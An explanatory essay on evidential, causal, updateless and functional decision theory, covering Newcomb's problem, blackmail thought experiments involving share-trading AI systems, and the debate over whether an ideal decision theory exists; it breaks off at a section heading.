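# Ideal decision theory, agents that can only approximate it, and whether causal reasoning is good enough

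## Decision theories, ideal agents and the question at issue

Decision theory is the study of which option an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. *A* decision theory is a particular rule for picking the best option. Philosophers have argued for about half a century over two such rules, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). The two rules pick the same option in ordinary choices but different options in a family of puzzles where someone has predicted the agent's choice or made a copy of the agent.

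In the 2010s, researchers worried about the safety of very capable AI systems took up these puzzles. Some of them, notably at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded that nobody can yet state precisely what the best decision is, and that someone should do so before engineers build machines that approximate it. Some critics answer that a rule designed for a reasoner with unlimited computing power may work badly for one with limited power. Others think that causal reasoning may be all a powerful system needs, even if it does badly in the puzzles.

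### Expected utility, read two ways

An agent that faces a choice can put a number on each possible outcome, its *utility*, which measures how much the agent wants it. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\ \text{if}\ a)\,U(o)$$

Here *a* is an act, *o* runs over the outcomes and *U* is the utility. The best act is the one with the highest total.

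The probabilities that weight each outcome have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who decides not to study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to treat his chance of passing as fixed. Suppose that studying raises it from 50% to 90%, that passing adds 10 to his utility, and that the effort of studying subtracts 1. Then his expected utility is 8 if he studies and 5 if he doesn't.

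EDT and CDT differ over the words "if *a*":

$$\text{EDT:}\ \ \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o) \qquad\qquad \text{CDT:}\ \ \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid do(a))\,U(o)$$

*P*(*o* | *a*) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome, given that one learns the agent did *a*. *P*(*o* | *do*(*a*)) is the probability of the outcome when one sets the act to *a* and changes only what the act causes. EDT therefore ranks acts by how good the news of each would be, and CDT ranks them by what each would bring about. Both sides accept the rest of the framework. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which proposes a rival to both rules, uses a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that covers EDT and CDT and leaves open only how an agent should imagine the results of each act.

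The *do* comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In his models, a function sets each variable's value from the values of its direct causes, and a diagram has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl 2012) defines an intervention on a variable as replacing the function that sets it with a constant and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This erases every arrow into the variable on the diagram.

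A graph with three nodes is enough to see the difference this makes. Take the smoking lesion, an imaginary case that Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A lesion makes people love smoking, and it also gives 99% of its bearers a fatal cancer, against 1% of everyone else. Smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at 1,000 and escaping the cancer at 1,000,000. The nodes are Lesion, Smoking and Payoff, with arrows from Lesion to Smoking, from Lesion to Payoff and from Smoking to Payoff. To evaluate smoking, a CDT agent:

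1. cuts the arrow from Lesion to Smoking;
2. sets Smoking to "yes";
3. follows the remaining arrow out of Smoking and recomputes Payoff, which rises by 1,000.

The probability of the lesion does not change, since Lesion is not downstream of Smoking. The result is a *causal counterfactual*, a situation in which only the act and its effects change. Smoking beats abstaining by 1,000 regardless of the agent's chance of having the lesion, so the CDT agent smokes.

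An EDT agent leaves the arrow from Lesion to Smoking in place, so she treats smoking as evidence that she has the lesion. Because cancer is so much worse than smoking is pleasant, even weak evidence is enough to change her choice. If the lesion is just over a tenth of a percentage point more probable given smoking than given abstaining, she abstains, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. Cases like this have turned many philosophers against EDT, but Ellery Eells gave a well-known defence of it. An agent who already feels the craving already has the evidence that she may have the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. This defence works for agents who know their own desires and choose by them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a decision theory ought to work for other agents too.

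CDT is older than its graphical form. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper stated it using the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to take this act, that state would obtain". In 1981 David Lewis stated it as an average over hypotheses about what depends causally on the act. These versions give the same recommendation in Newcomb's problem, the best-known of the puzzles.

### Newcomb's problem

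Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with a good record has already guessed the agent's choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that the agent would take that box alone.

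| | Predictor guessed "one box" | Predictor guessed "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, and let utility be proportional to money. An EDT agent treats the choice as evidence about the guess. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking two is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The EDT agent takes one box by a wide margin. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing in their passage on EDT, evidently a slip, since they get $990,000 from the same numbers a page later.)

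A CDT agent cuts the causal arrows that lead into the act. The predictor has already made its guess and the choice can't affect it, so the opaque box has the same probability *p* of being full under both options. Taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of *p*, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison. A competent predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the CDT agent usually finds the opaque box empty and leaves with $1,000.

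The predictor need not be anything like 99% accurate for the two theories to conflict. If it is right with probability *q* whichever option the agent takes, an EDT agent prefers one box when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,q \;>\; 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q) + 1{,}000,$$

that is, when *q* exceeds 50.05%. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general form. Write *r* for the ratio of the small prize to the large one; the conflict begins when average reliability passes (1 + *r*)/2. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough, given prizes this unequal. Lewis himself takes the thousand however reliable the prediction, because he would have the million or lack it regardless. Whether the CDT agent's poverty shows a fault in CDT, or only that the problem pays people to be irrational, is the oldest dispute in this literature.

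CDT's verdict depends on where the agent intervenes. A post on the forum Less Wrong, *Decision theory*, points out that an agent who intervenes on its own act must treat the act as uncorrelated with everything except its effects, and therefore as uncorrelated with the prediction. The same method gives one-boxing if the agent intervenes further back, on the circuitry that the predictor scanned or on the output of that circuitry's computation. Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) vary the computation.

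### The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner, and that Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". He was answering people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to teach anything. In his version, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. Each prisoner's choice therefore serves as a prediction of the other's. One good way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of them in the same predicament and watch, and a fellow prisoner is a rough replica.

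The best replicas are a deterministic program and its exact copy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes two such agents that play a game once, without communicating, each knowing that the other is identical. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

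A CDT agent again holds fixed whatever its act does not cause. If it assigns probability *p* to the copy cooperating, it values cooperation at 2*p* and defection at 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defection is worth 1 more for every *p*, so the agent defects. The copy runs the same program on the same inputs, so it also defects, and each receives 1 when both could have received 2. An EDT agent treats its own cooperation as conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates, so it cooperates unless it was already certain that it would defect.

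Soares and Fallenstein argue that the CDT agent goes wrong by giving weight to an outcome in which it defects and its copy cooperates. That outcome is causally possible but logically impossible, because one program cannot return two answers to one input. Defenders of CDT reply that the agent does better by defecting whatever the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein agree that if a programmer could alter just one of the two agents after the copying, the programmer should make it defect. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether deciding is more like altering one machine or more like settling what both machines do.

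Exact copies are rare, but EDT and CDT can disagree without one. Defecting here adds 1 whatever the other player does, and the other player's cooperation adds 2 whatever the agent does, so Lewis's ratio is one half and the threshold for disagreement is 75%. Against an opponent that matches the agent's move 90% of the time, EDT values cooperation at 1.8 and defection at 1.2, while CDT still recommends defection. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could face this situation with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict it 90% of the time. A decision is called a *Newcomblike problem* when something the act does not cause still depends on how the agent decides, for instance through a predictor or a copy. Outside such problems, the theories largely agree. Yudkowsky and Soares show that EDT, CDT and their own FDT all give the same answer when every correlation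 between the act and the rest of the world runs through the act's effects.

### Criteria and procedures

The two formulas can serve as criteria or as procedures. A *criterion* specifies what makes a decision right, while a *procedure* is the method an agent uses to reach one. In chess, a good criterion is that a move is right if no other move leads to a better result against best play. A player who used this as a procedure, examining every continuation to the end of the game before moving, would run out of time. A strong player uses rules of thumb and a shallow search, and one can still ask afterwards whether the move met the criterion.

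Writers on decision theory move between the two, often openly. Yudkowsky and Soares say the EDT formula can be read as a constraint on the agent's probabilities, as advice about how to imagine each option, or as an algorithm to program into a machine, and they read the CDT formula in the same ways. The blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* treats CDT strictly as an algorithm. The agent finds the node for its own action, lists the available actions and finds the payoff node. For each action, it overwrites the action node with that action and computes the expected payoff. It then returns the action with the highest expected payoff. The post applies this to a person who wonders whether to buy surgery on her palms to improve her fortune. The surgery costs $10 and has no effect on her destiny. With even odds of a good destiny ($100) or a bad one ($10), her expected payoff is $45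 with surgery and $55 without it.

The procedure is easy to carry out with four nodes and two actions but impossible with a realistic model of the world, as both papers acknowledge. Soares and Fallenstein call a CDT agent impractical because CDT assumes total knowledge of the world and evaluates every possible action. They are looking for a process that takes a description of a problem and identifies the best available decision, though they say it "could not be *run*, of course". They want it as a criterion for judging practical methods.

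### Ideal agents and embedded agents

An *ideal agent* is an imagined agent with unlimited computation and no errors of reasoning. The most fully worked-out example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can generate, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No computer could run it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as an intended "gold standard" for general intelligence, but also identifies its peculiar belief that it stands outside its environment and that nothing that happens there can overwrite its policy.

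No real agent is in that position. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who is inside the world she is trying to change. An *embedded agent* such as Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. She can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Because she is smaller than her world, it can contain other copies of her, which is how the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies arises. Her own action is also a fact about the world, which she might work out in advance. If she becomes certain that she will not do *a*, then *P*(*a*) is zero, and applying the EDT formula to *a* means dividing zero by zero.

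An agent can be both ideal and embedded. People sometimes confuse "ideal" with "unembedded", perhaps because AIXI is both. But the opposite of ideal is limited, while the opposite of embedded is *dualistic*, meaning separate from the environment, as a player is from a video game. An agent that reasons flawlessly could still have a twin in the next room, and EDT and CDT disagree about how such an agent should choose. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) locates this disagreement in non-dualistic decision theory, where an agent's action may be evidence about an environment that contains the agent. Soares and Fallenstein want an ideal procedure for choosing on behalf of embedded agents, which AIXI does not supply no matter how much computation it has.

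### Two questions

*Can a theory for ideal agents guide limited ones?* Yudkowsky and Soares study characters who follow the formulas exactly, expecting bounded versions of those characters to "exhibit similar strengths and weaknesses relative to one another". They argue that an agent approximating EDT will behave differently from one approximating CDT, even if both are imperfect. That is true, but it doesn't show that the approximations will rank in the same order as the ideals, because a limited agent's other errors might outweigh whatever it gains from approximating the better theory.

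Causal decision theory (CDT) is the prevailing theory among philosophers who distinguish it from evidential decision theory (EDT). Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that statistics, economics and many narrow AI systems already use its reasoning under other names. They respond to the view that CDT is "good enough" for capable systems by arguing that it is unfinished, because nobody has said how to locate "the agent's action" in a machine made of transistors that may overheat or break.

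How strong that reply is depends on what "enough" means. It could mean enough for capability, so that a system that reasons causally can do science, run a business or write software as well as anyone could want. Engineers have built useful causal planners even though parts of CDT are unfinished, and those gaps may never prevent them from doing so. Or it could mean enough for trust, so that people have good grounds for confidence in what the system will do in untested situations, including ones where another party has read its code and is betting on its next move. Someone could consistently hold that causal reasoning is enough for capability but not for trust.

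## The case for defining the ideal decision before approximating it

Any machine that makes decisions in the real world has to rely on heuristics, shortcuts that usually give good results with the computing power available. Soares and Fallenstein ask what could justify confidence in such a shortcut. A good record in tests supports it only in situations like the ones tested. To argue that it will also work elsewhere, an engineer has to define a good decision and then explain why the shortcut tends to find one. They conclude that anyone who lacks a formal account of the best decision probably isn't ready to write heuristics for finding it.

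Soares and Fallenstein (2014) compare decision theory with probability theory in their wider research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Someone who knows the rules of Bayesian inference, which specify how evidence should change a degree of belief, could have a very capable machine look for ever better approximations to those rules. Someone who lived before probability theory could only ask the machine for good ways to revise their confidence, and would struggle to tell whether the answer was any good.

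Soares and Fallenstein argue that people need the theory to be confident in a system, but they leave open how much people can build without it. They grant that working devices have often come before the theory that explained them. They want the theory first in this case because they think a very capable system's mistakes could kill people.

### The chess analogy

Soares and Fallenstein use computer chess as their model for this kind of theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, in an essay on a supposed chess-playing automaton called the Mechanical Turk, that no mechanism could play chess. He reasoned that the gears of Charles Babbage's calculating machine could carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Soares and Fallenstein admire the essay but think Poe lacked an idea that Claude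 Shannon supplied in 1950.

Shannon described an ideal player that works with a tree of possible games. The tree branches at each turn into every legal move, and it continues until every branch ends in a win, a draw or a loss. The player then works backwards and gives each position *s* a value:

$$v(s)=\begin{cases}\text{the result} & \text{if the game is over at } s\\ \max_{s'} v(s') & \text{if it is the player's turn}\\ \min_{s'} v(s') & \text{if it is the opponent's turn}\end{cases}$$

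Here *s′* ranges over the positions one move away. The best move is the one that leads to the position with the highest value. This resolves Poe's difficulty, since the calculation includes a branch for every possible reply and the player doesn't need to know which one will come.

No machine can build the whole tree. With about thirty legal moves at each turn, a game of eighty turns can go in roughly 10¹¹⁸ ways. A practical program looks some way ahead, estimates *v* at the positions where it stops, and works backwards from those estimates as Shannon's player would from final results. Because *v* is defined, the programmer knows what the program is estimating. Counting a rook as five pawns is a good rule to the extent that the positions it scores highly have a high *v*. Soares and Fallenstein think it would have been very hard to justify confidence in such a rule before anyone understood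 the tree. They want to give general intelligence the kind of foundation that Shannon gave computer chess.

### From a definition to a practical method

When the decision theory paper came out, a reader objected online that nobody can in general find out what an agent will do without running it, unless they have a halting oracle. This is an imaginary device that correctly answers, for any program, whether the program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no program can do the same. Soares replied that he was happy to assume such an oracle to begin with, and he divided the work into stages:

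1. *Define the best choice.* Given a full description of a world and of an agent in it, say which of the agent's options is best. The definition may use a halting oracle and assume complete knowledge of logic and arithmetic. Nobody inside that world need be able to calculate the answer.
2. *Compute something like it.* Do this inside the world, on a computer with unlimited but finite power.
3. *Justify practical heuristics.* Judge the shortcuts that real machines can afford by how well they approximate the solution.

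The computer in the middle stage has to deal with what Soares and Fallenstein call *logical uncertainty*, which the definition avoids by assuming complete knowledge of logic. They picture a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. A reasoner may know every part of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. Even with complete knowledge of logic, the definition still has to specify what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

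Soares expects the middle stage to be much easier once somebody has the definition. Chess never needed that stage because its game tree is finite, so Shannon's definition is already a program that a big enough computer could run. The computer also isn't part of the game, whereas an embedded agent has to reason about a world that includes its own reasoning.

### Why evidential decision theory fails as the definition

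The first stage is to list the agent's options, work out what would happen under each, and pick the best. Working out what would happen is difficult when the agent and its world are deterministic, because the agent will do exactly one thing and the definition has to describe worlds in which it does something else. EDT conditions on the agent's taking each act, which is impossible for an act that has probability zero. An accurate enough description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every act except the one the agent will perform, so EDT cannot evaluate the others. An ordinary person can avoid this problem by not yet knowing what she will do, but Soares's first stage assumes full information about the agent.

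Soares and Fallenstein argue that restoring some uncertainty by hand, or considering a world with real randomness, doesn't solve the problem. Imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two acts, and will take the better one only if cosmic rays disrupt its hardware. The worse act is worth 6 and the better act 10, but repairing damage from cosmic rays subtracts 8. Given that the agent takes the better act, its hardware has almost certainly been damaged, so EDT assigns that act a value of about 2 and recommends the worse one. Yet taking the better act would not damage anything. EDT's valuation relies on a correlation between the act and what could cause it, when the agent needs to know what would follow from the act.

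Soares and Fallenstein's main example against EDT is Evidential Blackmail. An AI system that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. A scandal would cost the system $150 million. An honest researcher has read the system's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. She finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the system would pay her $100 million if she sent it a certain message. She sends the message if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and the system would refuse. The message explains all this and asks for the money, but doesn't reveal which of the two cases is true. Later writers call the case XOR Blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", because she sends the message if there is a scandal or the system would pay, but not both.

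| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| **System that would pay** | Message arrives; loses $100 million | No message; loses $150 million |
| **System that would refuse** | No message; loses nothing | Message arrives; loses $150 million |

An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. But the expected losses of the two kinds of system, in millions of dollars and before any message arrives, are

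$$\text{payer: } 0.996\times100+0.004\times150=100.2 \qquad\qquad \text{refuser: } 0.004\times150=0.6$$

Systems that pay and systems that refuse suffer scandals equally often, but those that pay also give away $100 million whenever there is no scandal. The researcher has threatened nothing, and she can neither cause nor prevent a scandal. Among systems that receive the message, those that pay lose less than those that refuse, but only because refusers hear from her only when there is a scandal. Even an EDT agent would commit itself to refusing if it could do so before the message came. A CDT agent refuses even after the message comes, because paying leaves it $100 million worse off whatever the chance of a scandal.

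Eells's defence of EDT in the smoking lesion case relied on the agent's knowledge of her own desires. Soares and Fallenstein assert that this defence fails against Evidential Blackmail, but they don't explain why. It fails because the scandal has no influence on the agent's desires. The scandal is connected with paying through the researcher's rule for sending messages, so an agent can know its own desires perfectly and still regard paying as excellent news. The only self-knowledge that would break this connection is knowing whether it will pay. If the agent is certain that it will refuse, it can already infer from the message that there is a scandal. But then paying has probability zero, and EDT can't evaluate it. Richard Jeffrey, Eells and Huw Price have tried to repair EDT by letting the agent reconsider once it has learned what it was about to do, but Soares and Fallenstein judge these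 repairs largely unsuccessful.

The example does need an extraordinarily good predictor. Suppose the researcher is right with probability *r*, whichever way the system decides. If the system refuses, the message might mean that there is a scandal or that she has made a mistake, and the probability of a scandal is

$$\frac{0.004\,r}{0.004\,r+0.996\,(1-r)}$$

At *r* = 99% this comes to 28%. Refusing then has an expected loss of about $43 million, well under the $100 million she is asking for, so an EDT agent refuses. It pays only if she is right more than about 99.8% of the time, whereas in Newcomb's problem EDT and CDT disagree even when the predictor is barely better than a coin. The case is therefore a fairly weak warning about what EDT-like machines would do in a real market. It is a stronger objection to EDT as a definition of the ideal decision, because Soares and Fallenstein want a procedure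 that *always* identifies the best action, and one clear failure rules a candidate out.

### The charge against causal decision theory

CDT handles Evidential Blackmail correctly, but Soares and Fallenstein reject it as the definition too. They object that it is incompletely specified, that a CDT agent gives in to a blackmailer who threatens it only after predicting that it will pay, and that the agent defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. They blame the defection on causal counterfactuals leaving out *logical* constraints, which are connections that hold between two computations even though neither affects the other. Such constraints can matter whenever other parties know something about how the agent decides and act on what they expect it to do.

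In the research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein remark that causal reasoning seems powerful enough to support systems smarter than humans, but that such systems could still act in systematically undesirable ways. They do not claim to know how to add the missing constraints. For example, it is unclear whether another player counts as a copy of the agent if it runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or if it matches the agent only 98% of the time.

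A defender of CDT can reject the charge by arguing that it measures the wrong thing. Soares and Fallenstein judge a decision rule by how well agents do when they run it. Lewis judged an act by what it adds, given how things already stand. By that measure, defection is the best action and the copies are merely unlucky to face each other. Any formal definition of "the best action" has to settle this dispute, so appealing to the definition can't show that it settles the dispute correctly.

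### Whether there is an ideal to define

Chess had no dispute of that kind, because everyone agreed on what counts as winning before Shannon wrote about it. The rules also determine which position results from each move, including moves the program will never make, so the hard part of defining a decision was already done. The analogy shows how useful a definition can be. Even AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, searches a tree of moves. But the analogy gives no reason to think that decisions in general have an ideal solution.

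Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this doubt in a 2018 essay on what he called "realism about rationality". According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the ensuing dispute, a realist thinks that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. A physicist can write a short equation for momentum and prove things with it. Fitness is indispensable to biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for an animal's fitness in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo listed belief in an ideal decision theory among the ideas that come naturally to a realist. He was sceptical because the only known examples of intelligence (human brains, animal brains and neural networks) are all messy.

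His later version of the point bears directly on Soares's first stage. One system can be more intelligent than another even if "perfect rationality" means nothing, just as one animal can be fitter than another without there being a perfectly fit animal. If the term is meaningless, a halting oracle would not help, because it can answer only questions that already make sense.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, answered that fitness is well defined in terms of an organism's expected number of descendants, and that biologists do a lot of mathematics with it. The details get messy when they apply it to a particular animal. Kosoy compared this with geography, where no simple equation describes the coastline of Africa, but we can expect a fairly simple theory of which continents are possible. On this view, a human brain is like a coastline, and we can learn little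 about intelligence in general from the brain's messiness.

Another participant objected that algorithms get more complicated as they get better, so the best ways of reasoning may be too complicated for any theory. For example, the schoolbook method of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps and is easy to explain. Methods that take about *n*^2.8 steps are harder to follow, and those that take about *n*^2.4 are much harder still. This seems a better objection to a simple *procedure* than to a simple *criterion*. The product that the faster methods compute still has a one-line definition, and mathematicians use that definition to verify that the methods are correct. Ngo and Kosoy disagree about whether "the best decision" also has a simple definition against which methods can be checked.

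Abram Demski thought rationality probably was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that this mattered little because biologists still needed the theory of evolution. He also said that researchers like him had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and were trying to take it apart and adapt it to limited agents. Ngo doubted that this would get far if the starting point was incoherent. Another researcher said they did not believe in a "true" decision theory, and that being so confused about agency was reason enough to study it.

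Rohin Shah, a researcher in machine learning safety, was more concerned with whether an ideal would be any use. Someone had suggested to him that an ideal reasoner might be like a Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine with no friction or other waste. Its efficiency depends only on the temperatures it works between:

$$\text{efficiency}=1-\frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

An engine running on steam at 450 kelvin in surroundings at 300 kelvin can turn at most a third of its heat into work, so an engineer whose engine converts a fifth knows how much room is left for improvement. Shah was unsure that reasoning has any such ideal. Even if it does, he thought it unlikely that researchers would find it, understand it deeply and use it to improve machine learning before powerful AI arrived by other routes. The history of engines gives his view some support, since people ran steam engines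 for more than a century before Sadi Carnot described the ideal one in 1824.

Shah also doubted that a theory of this kind would be precise enough to build on. A programmer can write *x* + *y* without thinking about circuits, because addition on a computer is so dependable that engineers have been able to stack many further layers on top of it. Less precise theories support conclusions close to themselves and not much more. The theory of evolution, for instance, implies that overuse of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. *Something like realism about rationality* sets out his argument in three premises:

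- It is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
- Real AI systems of the kind at issue are two or more levels above mathematical theories of embedded rationality.
- Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

One answer is that engineers can build on imperfect foundations if they allow for the errors. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail because its designers planned for that. Another answer is that the work doesn't call for so much precision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute hopes that a better understanding of counterfactuals will help people understand advanced systems in a general way, much as Bayesian ideas help machine learning researchers who never carry out the full Bayesian calculation. Shah said that the institute's results had little to do with understanding AlphaGo, the program that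 beat the world's best Go players. He was told in reply that similar older theories, including probability theory, game theory and CDT itself, had a lot to do with how people came to build such programs. That reply is fair, but it shows only that *some* theories of rational choice prove useful, and CDT did so without anyone first completing the definition that Soares and Fallenstein want.

The dispute was still going in 2025. Alex_Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compared the search for a theory of agents with Turing's work on computation, which also relied more on mathematics than on experiment, and suggested that Turing had been trying to build better computers. Readers pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics. If they are right, the example is an even clearer case of theory coming before application. But a critic replied that computation may be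 unusually easy to formalise neatly, and that people remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Alex_Altair admitted that more than three years of work had not yet produced a theory that made strong claims about real agents, and thought it might take a few more years.

Ngo wrote in a comment under Alex_Altair's post that his position had shifted "dramatically" and that he now held something very close to rationality realism. He would treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He gave no argument for the change in that comment. One can also expect a rich science of intelligent agency without expecting it to contain a single best rule for making decisions.

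Soares and Fallenstein concede that a satisfactory definition may not exist, or may come too late to be useful. In that case, they suggest, engineers might build a system that works out which decision theory people would have wanted if they had had more time to think. The engineers would have to trust the system to choose well without yet having a better theory to guide it, and Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that anyone understands decision theory well enough even for this.

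## Candidates for the ideal: choosing policies and reasoning about one's own algorithm

An EDT agent pays in Evidential Blackmail, and a CDT agent defects against its own copy. Most attempts to do better than both hold that an agent should choose a general rule for responding to whatever it might observe, and that it should treat its decision as the output of an algorithm that may be running in several places. In 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on Less Wrong, combined these two ideas in updateless decision theory (UDT).

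### Choosing a policy

Soares and Fallenstein explain a general rule with a case they call Counterfactual Blackmail. As in Evidential Blackmail, a researcher can predict exactly what a share-trading AI system will do. This time she has written a virus that would crash the market, costing her and the system at least $150 million each. Once she releases the virus, it lies dormant for a day, and the system can stop it only by wiring her $100 million. She hates risk, so she releases it only if she is confident that the system will pay.

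Once the virus is out, CDT and EDT agents both compare losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pay. The researcher can foresee this, so she releases the virus. If she foresaw that a system would refuse to pay, she would not release it, and the system would lose nothing.

A *policy* is a mapping from observations to actions, such as "if the virus appears, refuse". An agent that uses *policy selection* compares whole policies using the beliefs it held before it observed anything, picks the best one, and then does what that policy prescribes for what it observes. In this case the policy of paying loses $100 million and the policy of refusing loses nothing, so the agent refuses, even after the virus appears. Soares and Fallenstein say that such an agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is seeing a real virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. Such theories are called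 "updateless" because the agent picks its policy without first updating its beliefs on what it sees.

The general argument for policy selection is that an agent that picks the best policy can't expect to do worse than an ordinary agent, because one of the available policies is to respond to every observation just as the ordinary agent would. This holds only for what the agent expects before it observes anything. Suppose the researcher always releases the virus against systems that would pay, and mistakenly releases it against a fraction ε of those that would refuse. Refusing then loses $150ε million on average and paying loses $100 million, so refusing is the better policy whenever ε is below two thirds. But a refuser that faces the virus because of such a mistake still loses $50 million more than it would have by paying.

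Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. In their version the blackmailer asks for $1,000 and threatens damage of $1,000,000, which brings the threshold down to 0.1%. If she wrongly targets 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, and their agent refuses even when it knows that it is one of the unlucky ones. At 0.11% it pays. (They print 0.011%, evidently a slip.)

### Choosing for every copy

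Policy selection alone doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. The players have nothing to observe, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act, and an agent that uses causal counterfactuals still holds its copy's move fixed and defects. Such an agent also pays in Retro Blackmail, a blackmail problem in which the blackmailer uses an old copy of the agent's code.

When a UDT agent considers cooperating, it therefore supposes that the *algorithm* both machines are running returns "cooperate", whereas a CDT agent supposes that its own machine cooperates while the other does whatever it was going to do. The UDT agent's supposition is a *logical counterfactual*, which supposes that a fixed algorithm returns an output that it may not in fact return. If the algorithm returns "cooperate", both players cooperate and the agent gets 2. If it returns "defect", both defect and the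 agent gets 1. The agent therefore cooperates, even though it gives no weight to what its copy receives.

An EDT agent also cooperates here, but it would rely on any correlation between its act and the rest of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can infer what the other displays, because both displays depend on the same sum. The calculators' colours are also correlated if both happen to be pink, but buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. They say that two systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it. They want agents to respect this kind of dependence, as well as ordinary causation, and to ignore coincidences.

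### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is their name for theories that choose in this way. They write it as a modification of CDT:

$$\text{FDT:}\ \ \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,U \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\,\big]$$

*P* stands for the agent's beliefs, *x* for its observations, and *G* for a diagram of what depends on what, including what depends on computations. A CDT agent intervenes on its physical act, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on the node for the output of its own decision function given *P* and *x*. The change then spreads to everything downstream of that node, including other people's predictions.

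In Newcomb's problem the arrows from this node lead to both the act and the prediction, so the FDT agent values the options as an EDT agent does and takes one box. In the smoking lesion case no arrow leads from the node to the cancer, so the agent smokes. Gibbard and Harper had argued that a rational agent could not both take one box and smoke. To show that the cases differ, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments. She would commit to taking one box if she could do so before the predictor made its guess, because that would cause the predictor to fill the box, but she would not commit to giving up smoking, because that would do nothing for her health.

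EDT and CDT both do badly in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. An EDT or CDT agent wouldn't pay once in the city, because she would gain nothing by it. She knows this, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her to die. An FDT agent would pay, so she gets the ride.

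Yudkowsky and Soares note that Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor puts in the million if she predicts that the agent, *on seeing the million*, would leave the $1,000 behind. With a 99% accurate predictor, agents who would take both boxes win $11,000 on average, and agents who would take one win about $990,000. Under FDT, an agent who sees the million should therefore still leave the $1,000. Many people who think the hitchhiker should pay find this absurd, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that they are reacting to how the stories are told. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later presented FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

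### Three axes

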